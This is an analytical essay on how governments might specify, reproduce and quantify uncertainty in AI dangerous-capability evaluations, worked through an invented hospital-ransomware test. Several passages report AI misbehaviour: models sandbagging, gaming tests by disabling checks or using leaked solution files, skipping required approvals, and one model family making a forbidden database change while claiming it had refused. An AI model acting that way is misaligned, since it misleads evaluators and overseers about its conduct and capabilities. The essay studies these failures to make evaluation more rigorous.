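A register of policy-relevant evaluations would need more than a name and a purpose for each entry. For each result, it could record the exact versions of the AI model and tasks, the decision that relies on the result, the commissioner, the materiality grade, the decision threshold and the expiry date, and link to the specification and assurance statement. It should also show which results share tasks, grading software or assumptions. The Federal Reserve calls the combined effect of such overlaps aggregate risk. If three decisions all relied on ExploitBench, one fault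 in its scoring could undermine all three, and an official who read only one of the files would not see that the other two also relied on it.

This need not become a huge catalogue. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may only need to identify the quantitative models it considers immaterial and watch for changes that would make them material. The line in the background briefing would get a short entry on the same basis.

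Some entries would have to stay inside government. The national security exemption would cover the classified cyber scores under the June executive order. The British guidance also lets a department withhold an entry when people might change their behaviour after learning about it. This is a real concern here because a developer could train a model on the kinds of task it knows a government uses. A public entry could name the ability and the decision without naming the tasks.

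### Writing the specification

The specification turns the commissioner's concern into something an analyst can test, and the assurer later checks the finished work against it. For an AI evaluation, it would need a policy question, a threat model, a construct, a decision threshold, a tolerable error and an expiry date.

In the example, the minister must decide whether to restrict the AI model to vetted customers. A test could accurately measure how good the model is at hacking without helping the minister much, because a restriction would achieve little if criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good. The minister's rule does not include this comparison. The analyst should point this out before testing starts, when it is still easy to add another model to the plan.

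The threat model describes who might do what harm, and how. CSIS compares causing harm to getting over a gate with a ladder, whose rungs are the attacker's skills, money and equipment. AI can add missing rungs, but the height of the gate and the rungs already in place differ between attackers. In the invented specification, the attacker is a criminal with basic computer skills who has bought stolen passwords and wants to shut down a hospital's network for ransom. The missing rung is the skill to get from one stolen password to control of the network. CSIS also wants the evaluation to state which human steps and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same AI ability helps defenders. Here it probably does, because the hospital's security staff could use the model to find weaknesses before the attacker does.

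The construct is the ability that the test is supposed to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators list what the construct leaves out and measure its components separately. In the example, the construct is the share of intrusion tasks, of the kind and difficulty found in hospital networks, that the AI model completes in a single attempt without expert help. It leaves out choosing a victim, collecting the ransom and avoiding arrest.

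The minister has set the decision threshold at 50% success on a single attempt, but the right threshold depends on how many attempts a criminal can make. An AI model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A 50% threshold may be much too high if failed attempts take little money or effort and go unnoticed, but about right if the first failure sets off an alarm.

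Anthropic's experience suggests that even a developer can struggle to define a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI models that automate AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, with automation as a plausible cause. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

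On 10 November the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on the AI models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concludes that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. To avoid such an argument, a minister should have the specification state that the 50% applies to results observed from the version the institute tested, with the tools the institute supplied.

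Tolerable error is harder to express as a single figure. An error of five percentage points would hardly matter if the AI model scored 80%, but it could reverse the decision if the model scored 52%. The Government Analysis Function therefore asks commissioners to say, if they can, what different degrees of uncertainty would mean for the decision. The analyst cannot guess, for example, whether the minister cares much more about wrongly leaving the AI model on sale than about wrongly restricting it.

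The expiry date, or "sunset date" in the British guidance, is the date after which nobody should use the analysis. Reassuringly low scores expire fastest, because better prompts and tools can raise the performance of an unchanged AI model. A score of 40% in January may be too low by June. High scores last longer, although they matter less once defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the tasks represent. In 2024 Anthropic changed the interval between its full assessments from three months' worth of such improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led to frequent testing at the expense of quality. The example's specification also sets the expiry date at six months, or sooner if the developer changes the AI model.

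### From "serious harm" to 62%

The minister fears that the AI model could help a novice do serious harm. At least seven steps lead from that fear to a score and then to a restriction, and each depends on an assumption. British analysts keep an assumptions log, which records how much each assumption matters, how reliable it is, when and why someone made it, and who approved it. The table gives shortened entries for the invented example.

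| Step | Assumption | If the assumption is wrong | Reliability | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From serious harm to a ransom attack on a hospital | This attack is typical of the harms the minister fears | The test misses other dangers, such as attacks on power supplies | Medium, after advice from security agencies | Minister |
| From the attack to the missing skill | The criminal can get everything else | A high score exaggerates the danger | Medium | Minister |
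| From the missing skill to an AI model working alone | A novice with the AI model does about as well as the AI model by itself | The score could be too high or too low | Low, because nobody has run an uplift trial | Minister and analyst |
| From the AI model's ability to 40 tasks | The tasks resemble real hospital networks | The score does not carry over to real attacks | Medium | Analyst |
| From 40 tasks to 200 runs | The institute got the AI model's best performance | The score is too low | Medium | Analyst |
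| From 200 runs to 62% | The grading software counts only real successes | The score could be too high or too low | High, after staff checked a sample by hand | Analyst |
| From 62% to a restriction | Novices become a serious threat at about 50% | The government acts too early or too late | Low, because the figure is a judgement | Minister |

The institute can improve the entries under the analyst's name by writing more tasks, trying harder to elicit the ability or marking more runs by hand. The other entries depend on people outside the institute, and they include both of the assumptions with low reliability, which extra runs would not make more reliable. An uplift trial would help with the third step, where the gap between written protocols and laboratory work in biology suggests a lot can go wrong.

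*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers' safety plans depend on a usually unstated inference that an AI model is probably safe if evaluators cannot get it to do a set of proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous activity. This inference holds only if evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, the model would have to be able to do the proxy tasks before it could do the dangerous activity, and evaluators have elicited the model's full ability. The paper argues that regulators should require developers to publish and defend these assumptions.

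Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, provided that evaluators understand the attackers' methods well and can test versions of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI model that acts on its own, because it might find a route that no human had considered, or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about future AI models need further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to notice them before the danger arises, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify robustly.

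Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. The second condition is very demanding, because they themselves believe that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present. A regulator who applied it literally would probably have to halt much of frontier AI development. A government that did not want a halt could still require the list of assumptions and the review, so that a minister could at least see where the argument is weak. Developers already do a little of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misaligned AI models from eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient".

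Proxy tasks are also hard to choose under the minister's rule, which restricts an AI model that scores 50% or above on a single set of 40 tasks and does not restrict one that scores lower. To conclude that a model is safe because it failed, evaluators need tasks that any dangerous model could do, so fairly easy tasks are suitable. Very hard tasks are better for concluding that a model is dangerous because it succeeded, since only a dangerous model should be able to do them. The analyst therefore has to defend the same 40 tasks as suitable for both conclusions.

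### How often tests measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The International Network advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures that ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome. If it is only related, they should use threat models and expert knowledge to build evidence for the connection. ExploitBench would need such evidence before anyone used it to judge the risk to hospitals.

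Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, collects signs that tests of AI agents are often flawed. One study of ten popular benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven of them, and agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. Another study found that success rates changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no statistic for how much graders agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field could be quite different.

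Caban's central argument is that losses at different stages multiply. If a test keeps 70% of its validity after the choice of tasks, 80% of that after simulation and 75% of that after grading, it ends up with 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. That seems right, since validity has no agreed unit and Caban could not put a figure on the grading stage for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. Still, the same logic applies to an assumptions log. If each of the seven assumptions in the table had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48%, which a reviewer who approved them one at a time might not notice.

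Caban's more practical proposal sets the required agreement between graders according to what depends on the score. Caban measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Exploratory work would need an alpha of at least 0.67, safety and risk scoring 0.70, and scores that decide a product's release or regulatory compliance 0.80. The two higher thresholds are Caban's own suggestions. Under these thresholds, the 62% could go into a background briefing if its graders agreed moderately well, but basing the restriction on it would require an alpha of at least 0.80.

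Sometimes no suitable public test exists. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A government worried about these capabilities would have to commission new tasks or use something other than a public question set.

### Who carries the burden of doubt

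The minister's rule does not cover what to do when testing leaves real doubt about whether the AI model is above or below 50%. The government could act only when testers have shown the capability, or it could act unless they have ruled it out. The two policies lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they can lead to opposite decisions from the same score when it is near the threshold.

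Anthropic chose the more cautious policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had set a threshold, called CBRN-3, for AI models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models above the threshold needed stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company also required these safeguards for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

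The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold for stricter safeguards. With Opus 4 it "could not rule out the need" for them, so it switched them on while its evaluations continued, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary. It also observed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

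A mistake would have done fairly little harm. The new filters blocked a narrow class of requests, at first only about biological weapons, and they caused some false alarms and required moderately more computing. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before it definitely needed them. A government that took an AI model away from its customers would do much more harm, as the export controls of June 2026 showed.

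Comparing the harm from a missed danger with the harm from a needless restriction gives a rough guide to how much doubt to accept. If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm, restricting the AI model does less expected harm than leaving it alone once the chance that it is over the threshold passes 10%, the point at which the two expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). By the same arithmetic, a minister who insists on being 95% sure before acting is treating a needless restriction as 19 times worse than a missed danger, a ratio few ministers would defend after an attack on a hospital. A milder measure, like Anthropic's filters, does less harm if unnecessary, so weaker evidence can justify it.

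Who bears the burden of proof also affects the quality of the tests. If a government acts only on proof of danger, a developer gains from a weak test that proves nothing. Requiring the developer to rule the danger out gives it a reason to pay for a thorough test. But when the science is too immature to rule a capability out, this policy will restrict capable AI models even if they are harmless.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy used tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that an AI model was far enough from the thresholds, explaining that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It later applied this requirement to Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the month that Opus 4 came out, still contained a commitment not to train or deploy AI models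 capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For future AI models, it has dropped fixed lists of safeguards and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for AI models that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. On 2 December the latest version of the policy it listed was still version 3.4, from July.

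The duty to argue that an AI model is safe has therefore moved largely into the recommendations, although Anthropic still leans towards caution on biology, as its treatment of Mythos 5.1 shows. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company can shift the burden of proof whenever it revises a voluntary policy, so government officials who rely on a particular rule should write it into their own specification.

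A law could place the burden of proof on the government instead. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block an AI model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would also have to convince a court that the danger was imminent. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

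It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a state that bans a product than from a company that limits its own. But a success rate on 40 cyber tasks does not measure deaths or financial losses, so even a score of 100% could not meet a standard defined in those terms without a great deal of other evidence. An analyst who expects the decision to be challenged in court needs to know this before choosing the tasks.

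In the example, the minister signs a rule with three possible responses before the first run, when nobody yet knows that the score will be 62%. The institute will calculate a 95% range around its score. If the whole range is at or above 50%, the government will restrict the AI model to vetted customers. If the whole range is below 50%, it will do nothing. If the range includes values on both sides of 50%, the developer must check the identity of new customers who want to use the model for cyber work, while the institute tests the model on more tasks.

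## Making the result reproducible

The institute then runs the 40 tasks and reports its 62%. The developer, which would lose customers under the restriction, asks for somebody to repeat the work. Repeating the work could mean four things, only one of which should produce exactly 62% again.

### Four ways to repeat a result

The easiest check is to rerun the analysis code on the outputs the institute saved. The Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* (2022) calls analysis reproducible when it reliably returns the same results from the same data and methods. Here, an analyst would run the grading software over the 200 saved transcripts and should count 124 successes again. Any other total means a file is missing or the code has changed, unless an AI model does the grading, since its marks can vary between runs.

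An analyst could also rerun the test on the same AI model. The new total will probably differ, because the model picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can turn down the randomness with a setting called temperature, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A second total of 118 or 129 would be unremarkable, but 60 would suggest that something had changed.

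A different laboratory could repeat the test with its own computers, staff and agent software (the program that lets an AI model use tools and work in steps). If its score is far from 62%, the original result probably depended on a detail the institute didn't record. Another team could instead write new tasks based on hospital networks and see whether the AI model again succeeds more than half the time. This could reveal that the original 40 tasks were badly chosen, which the other checks would miss because they reuse those tasks.

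| What somebody repeats | Effect of random sampling | If the developer updates the AI model | If the developer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code on the saved outputs | None, unless an AI model does the grading | None, unless the update is to the AI grader | None, unless the AI grader has gone |
| The same test on the same AI model | The score moves a little each time | Impossible, unless the old version is still available | Impossible |
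| The same test in another laboratory | The score moves a little each time | Impossible, and the laboratory may not notice the change | Impossible |
| A different test of the same ability | The score moves a little each time | Possible, but the result describes the new version | Impossible for that AI model |

Updates can be hard to spot because a provider may change how an AI model runs without changing its name, for instance by storing the model's internal numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation). The same model can also have materially different capabilities depending on which provider offers it. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few tasks first, compare the results with the developer's published scores, and investigate any large gap.

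An evaluator can do less when a developer withdraws a model. After Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no outside laboratory could have rerun a test on either for more than two weeks. A department could ask the developer to promise to keep the tested version running until the result expires, which is after six months in the example. Without that promise, the transcripts may be the only evidence left after a withdrawal.

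### How much results vary between runs

The Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models. The same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, frequently succeeded on one run and failed on another. The researchers warned that a single run can seriously overestimate or underestimate what an AI model can do.

In the final version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each model on every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the developer allows it. To measure consistency, they calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the attempts all succeed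 or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

In the invented test, the 124 successes could come from 24 tasks that the AI model always solves, one that it solves four times in five, and 15 that it never solves, for a consistency of 0.98. They could also come from 36 tasks that it solves three times in five and four that it solves four times in five, for a consistency of 0.07. Both patterns give a success rate of 62%. With the first, the institute could tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix. With the second, an attack on almost any of the 40 networks might work one day and fail the next.

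Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the AI models, and newer ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. For many models, rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning could alter the outcome. Most did handle tool failures well when the researchers deliberately caused them.

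Neither set of tasks concerns dangerous capabilities, and the researchers used only one agent program for each, so the consistency scores may not apply to cyberattacks. But *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) also shows the risk of relying on one run. It ran nine AI models 2,128 times on simulated office work and checked whether they did damage, such as making a change that needed a committee's approval without getting it. No model did damage on every run of any task. The most capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, skipped the approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Five attempts, as in the invented test, would still miss it about 42% of the time (0.84⁵).

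### Pipelines and run records

British government statisticians make their work repeatable with a method called the Reproducible Analytical Pipeline (RAP), which the culture department and the Government Digital Service developed in 2017. It replaces spreadsheets and manual copying with code that carries out every step from the data to the published figure.

The Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* sets out the minimum standard for a pipeline. Analysts should remove as many manual steps as possible and document the rest. They should use open-source software, preferably R or Python, and keep the code under version control, which records every change. Another analyst should check that the work is reproducible, and the documentation should stay with the code. Automated tests of each part of the code and checks on incoming data come at a later stage. *Introducing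 best practice for reproducibility in government*, by Munro, Delong-Smith and colleagues, lists seven criteria for the minimum and seven more for an advanced pipeline. The AQuA Book only recommends pipelines, but says that any pipeline analysts build "shall" meet the minimum.

Take-up was patchy in 2022, when the Government Analysis Function published its strategy. Many analysts could not get the software installed, and managers thought the method too burdensome for one-off work. Analysts also complained that their source data kept changing, which makes an old result impossible to reproduce, even with good code, unless someone has saved the original data.

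This last problem is worse for AI evaluations because the AI model is what changes, and it usually sits on a company's servers. An institute can keep every version of its grading code but not a copy of the model. It therefore also needs a record of each run, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test or, if that is impossible, to see exactly what happened. Most of the record entries listed below follow the International Network's advice.

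| Entry | What the institute writes down | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI model snapshot | Exact version, provider, dates, settings, and whether safeguards were on | Somebody retests a different version under the same name |
| Prompts | The full text, including versions the institute tried and dropped | A small change of wording moves the score |
| Tools | The agent software, the programs available and any internet access | Better agent software makes the same AI model look much stronger |
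| Token and time budgets | The most text the AI model may process and the longest it may work | A longer attempt succeeds where a short one failed |
| Number of attempts | Five per task, all of which count | A reader takes 62% to mean one success in five tries |
| Grader version | The code and, for an AI grader, its version, instructions and marks | New marks differ from old ones and nobody knows why |
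| Exclusions | Every run left out, and the rule for leaving it out | Dropped failures raise the score |
| Transcripts | All 200, with the grader's own logs | Nobody can check a disputed success |

Exclusions need particular attention because they look harmless. If 20 of the 76 failures were software crashes and the analyst dropped them, the score would rise from 62% (124 ÷ 200) to 69% (124 ÷ 180). Khurdi's rule was to count every run whose request reached an AI model, so Khurdi kept runs that then hit an error and excluded one batch of 16 requests that never reached a model.

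The record should also say which tasks the institute used to improve its prompts. The International Network says that tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. If the 40 tasks are the final set, the institute would need to build between 133 and 200 in all.

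Even a detailed record can be wrong. Khurdi's logs showed a limit of 16,384 tokens (fragments of words) on each response, but the software never read that setting, and the real limit was 4,096. Anybody who copied the figure from the logs would have unknowingly run the test with four times the real limit. Khurdi reported this error and also admitted not recording quantisation. An institute could avoid the logging error by saving the actual request it sent to the provider.

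### Checking the code and reading the transcripts

A complete record lets others check a result, but rerunning faulty code reproduces the wrong answer. To find the error, someone has to read the code or test it on cases with known answers.

METR found such a fault in its own work. It estimates each AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To do this, it fits a curve to the model's success rates, which fall as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the code contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). METR didn't need to repeat any tests, because the mistake was entirely in the analysis. But an error that mainly inflates the newest results also makes progress look faster than it is, and governments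 pay attention to that trend.

Graders can cause larger errors. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. A week after its developers published a score for Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them the same model did far better with different agent software, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page says the improvement was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. Aigazine, a news site, puts the score at 78% with automatic grading and 95% after human review. If those figures are right, correcting the grading alone added 17 percentage points. If grading had inflated the invented result by the same amount, the correct score would be 45%, below the minister's threshold.

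Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer service benchmark contained errors, such as a wrong answer marked as right or ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the AI models. The errors had also made some models look overconfident, because those models had given high confidence to correct answers that were marked wrong.

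A few faulty tasks can invalidate a claim of near-perfect performance. According to METR (2026), measuring the length of task at which an AI model succeeds 99% of the time (its 99% time horizon) would require the share of broken or mislabelled tasks to be far below 1%. Otherwise, scores might never rise above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a very low score warrants particular suspicion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier AI model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is most often broken. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, a task calls for a script but doesn't specify where to save it. If the grader checks only one folder, a correct script can fail. If a cyber test had the same fault, a minister could mistake the low score for evidence that the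 model is safe. Anthropic recommends writing a solution to each task and confirming that it passes the grader, which proves that the task is possible.

Transcripts also reveal false successes. AI models can score highly without doing the work, for example by looking up answers online, switching off a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment. An institute could read all the transcripts if there were 200, but with many thousands it would need software to search for suspicious behaviour and people to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts.

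But a transcript is largely an AI model's own account. In Khurdi's study, one family of AI models made a forbidden change to a database while stating that it had refused. Anybody grading only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Khurdi caught the change by comparing the database before and after the run. For the hospital tasks, the institute should therefore save the final state of the target computers along with the transcripts.

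### Releasing the individual results

Outsiders find mistakes that a team has missed. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting an error in how an earlier version of their paper calculated consistency. Those readers had the formula, and they could not have checked the calculation from a figure such as "62%" alone.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish every response and its score whenever the law and ethics allow. For the invented test, they would publish 200 entries, each with the task, the exact input, the AI model's settings, its response and the score. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 test items. Its format separates the original question from the version the AI model received, because evaluators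 often adapt the wording.

With this much data, analysts can look for odd patterns. If strong AI models keep failing a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may well be wrong. One institute's results for one AI model on 40 tasks would reveal much less, so the benefit depends on many evaluators using the same format. The archive also consists of widely used benchmarks, so it shows that sharing ordinary test results is feasible, but not that evaluators could share sensitive results, such as a successful attack on a hospital network.

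*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the strength of a safety claim to what others can check. Researchers submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would list each safety claim in their paper, its scope and the material needed to test it. If they publish that material, the claim would get full weight. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine the material instead, and the claim would get strong but qualified support. If neither is possible, the claim could appear as background but could not justify a statement that an AI model is below a threshold or fit for release. Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice among these three tiers.

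Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They regard its disclosure as the most cooperative available at the time. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI did its own evaluation. Yet Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

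A conference can impose such rules only on papers submitted to it, not on system cards. A department could still adopt the idea for its own advice to ministers, with an exception for claims that an AI model has *crossed* a threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues would deny full weight to these claims too if they cannot be checked. That is sensible for a scientific paper, but a minister may have to act on a warning before anybody can confirm it.

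### When the evidence has to stay secret

Developers and institutes have good reasons not to publish everything. The transcript of a successful biology test could work as instructions. Published tasks can end up in training data, and later AI models can then recall the answers. Prompts and agent software may also be commercially valuable. These reasons don't justify keeping poor records, or withholding them from an assurer who is bound to secrecy. The government's pipeline guidance already allows for confidential work, which analysts can share within their department instead of publicly.

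The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has suggested its own three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects early thinking among its members. The public would normally get the research question, the general method, the AI models tested, the main findings, the limitations and an example question with any hazardous details removed. Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers would also get the detailed methods, the full threat model and the techniques used to improve performance. Private test questions and specific weaknesses in an AI model would go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security officials.

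Under these tiers, a member of the public could do none of the four kinds of repetition for a private biology test without writing a new test. Many trusted researchers could criticise the method but could not rerun the test, because they would not have the questions. The Forum says that many experts wanted the performance-improving techniques to be public, but that there was too little agreement. It also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim an AI model *cannot* do something, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim. If developers followed that advice, the tiers would be more useful to governments. As the tiers stand, readers can learn what an evaluator did but have to trust that it was done correctly.

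Sealed test sets guard against leakage. The institute keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, at least until it runs them on a developer's servers. After that, it relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it recalculated its results without the public tasks, the time horizons of most models changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

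Opus 4.6 scored higher on the public tasks than on the sealed ones, almost entirely because of five public tasks that involve optimising something, which it seems to be unusually good at. METR considers the high scores legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Comparing sealed with public tasks can therefore raise a suspicion that tasks leaked into training, but cannot settle it. Sealing also hides bad tasks, because outsiders see only a single percentage and could not tell if half the test's reference answers were wrong.

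The Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly addresses leakage by encrypting the transcripts it publishes and telling readers how to decrypt them. This should keep the text out of training data that companies collect automatically from the web, while people can still read it. Because any reader can decrypt the transcripts, the method would not be suitable for dangerous content such as instructions for making a weapon.

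A trusted body is the strongest of these options because it could see everything. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would be one example, and the federally funded research centres in Liu's proposal could be others. Such a body could rerun the code, repeat the test while the AI model is still available and tell the government whether the results agree. Everyone else would have to trust its competence and independence.

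Agreement between the two sets of results would also not prove that they are correct. A body that reran METR's old code on METR's data would have got the same inflated time horizons. To catch such errors, the body needs permission to read the code and the answer key, and enough time to write some tasks of its own.

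## Calculating and stating the uncertainty

The minister's rule depends on a 95% range, so an analyst at the institute has to calculate one from 124 successes in 200 runs. At least three methods are available, and they give ranges of 57 to 67%, 55 to 69% and 50 to 74%. Only the last range, before rounding, extends below the 50% threshold. The choice of method can therefore determine whether customers lose access to the AI model.

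A 95% range, or confidence interval, comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. It usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The standard error is the typical amount the score would vary between repetitions. The methods differ in what a repetition involves, particularly whether it would use the same 40 tasks or new ones.

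### Three ranges for one score

The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, divides by the number of runs and takes the square root. For a 62% success rate over 200 runs, that is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 55% to 69%.

This is wrong because the institute made five attempts at each of 40 tasks, not one attempt at each of 200 unrelated tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If the AI model has already broken into a network three times, a fourth success adds little information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview five people in each of 40 households, because people who live together tend to have similar incomes and opinions.

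The remedy is to treat the task, rather than the run, as the unit of analysis. The analyst calculates a success rate for each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 40 rates by √40. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.38 (it equals the failure rate only by coincidence), so the standard error is 0.38 ÷ 6.32 = 0.060, or 6.0 points. The multiplier should also rise from 1.96 to 2.02 because the analyst has estimated the standard deviation from only 40 numbers. The range is then 49.8% to 74.2%.

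The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimate. It is the square of the clustered standard error divided by the square of the textbook one, here about 3, so the 200 runs carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. The design effect also equals 1 + (attempts per task − 1) × the correlation between attempts at the same task, so a design effect of 3 with five attempts per task implies a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation of that size is realistic for AI agents. Khurdi cites ClawsBench, a benchmark of office work, whose developers found a correlation of 0.48. Khurdi's own data on whether agents did damage gave 0.21, which would make the design effect about 1.8.

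The narrowest range, 57 to 67%, applies if the reader only wants to know how often the AI model succeeds on these 40 tasks. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks, so the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts at each task. For each task, the analyst multiplies the success rate by the failure rate and divides by four, which is one less than the number of attempts. The 40 results add up to about 0.95. Dividing that by 40² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

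*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact tasks in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is expected performance on the wider set of tasks they represent. It tests the distinction on 22 AI models and three sets of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Someone who read only the narrower intervals, those for benchmark accuracy, could therefore conclude that one model is better when a new set of questions might not confirm it.

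The textbook range is too wide for accuracy on the exact tasks tested and too narrow for accuracy on tasks of the same kind. The minister's specification requires the second measure, generalised accuracy, because criminals will attack real hospital networks, which differ from the institute's 40 test networks.

### What the choice does to the decision

The minister's rule requires identity checks and more tasks when the range includes values both above and below 50%. The table compares this rule with two simpler policies, which differ in who is disadvantaged when the result is uncertain.

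| Range | Minister's rule | Restrict only if the tests show danger | Restrict unless the tests rule danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 67%, for these exact tasks | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 55 to 69%, with runs wrongly treated as independent | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 50 to 74%, for tasks of this kind | Identity checks and more tasks | Do not restrict | Restrict |

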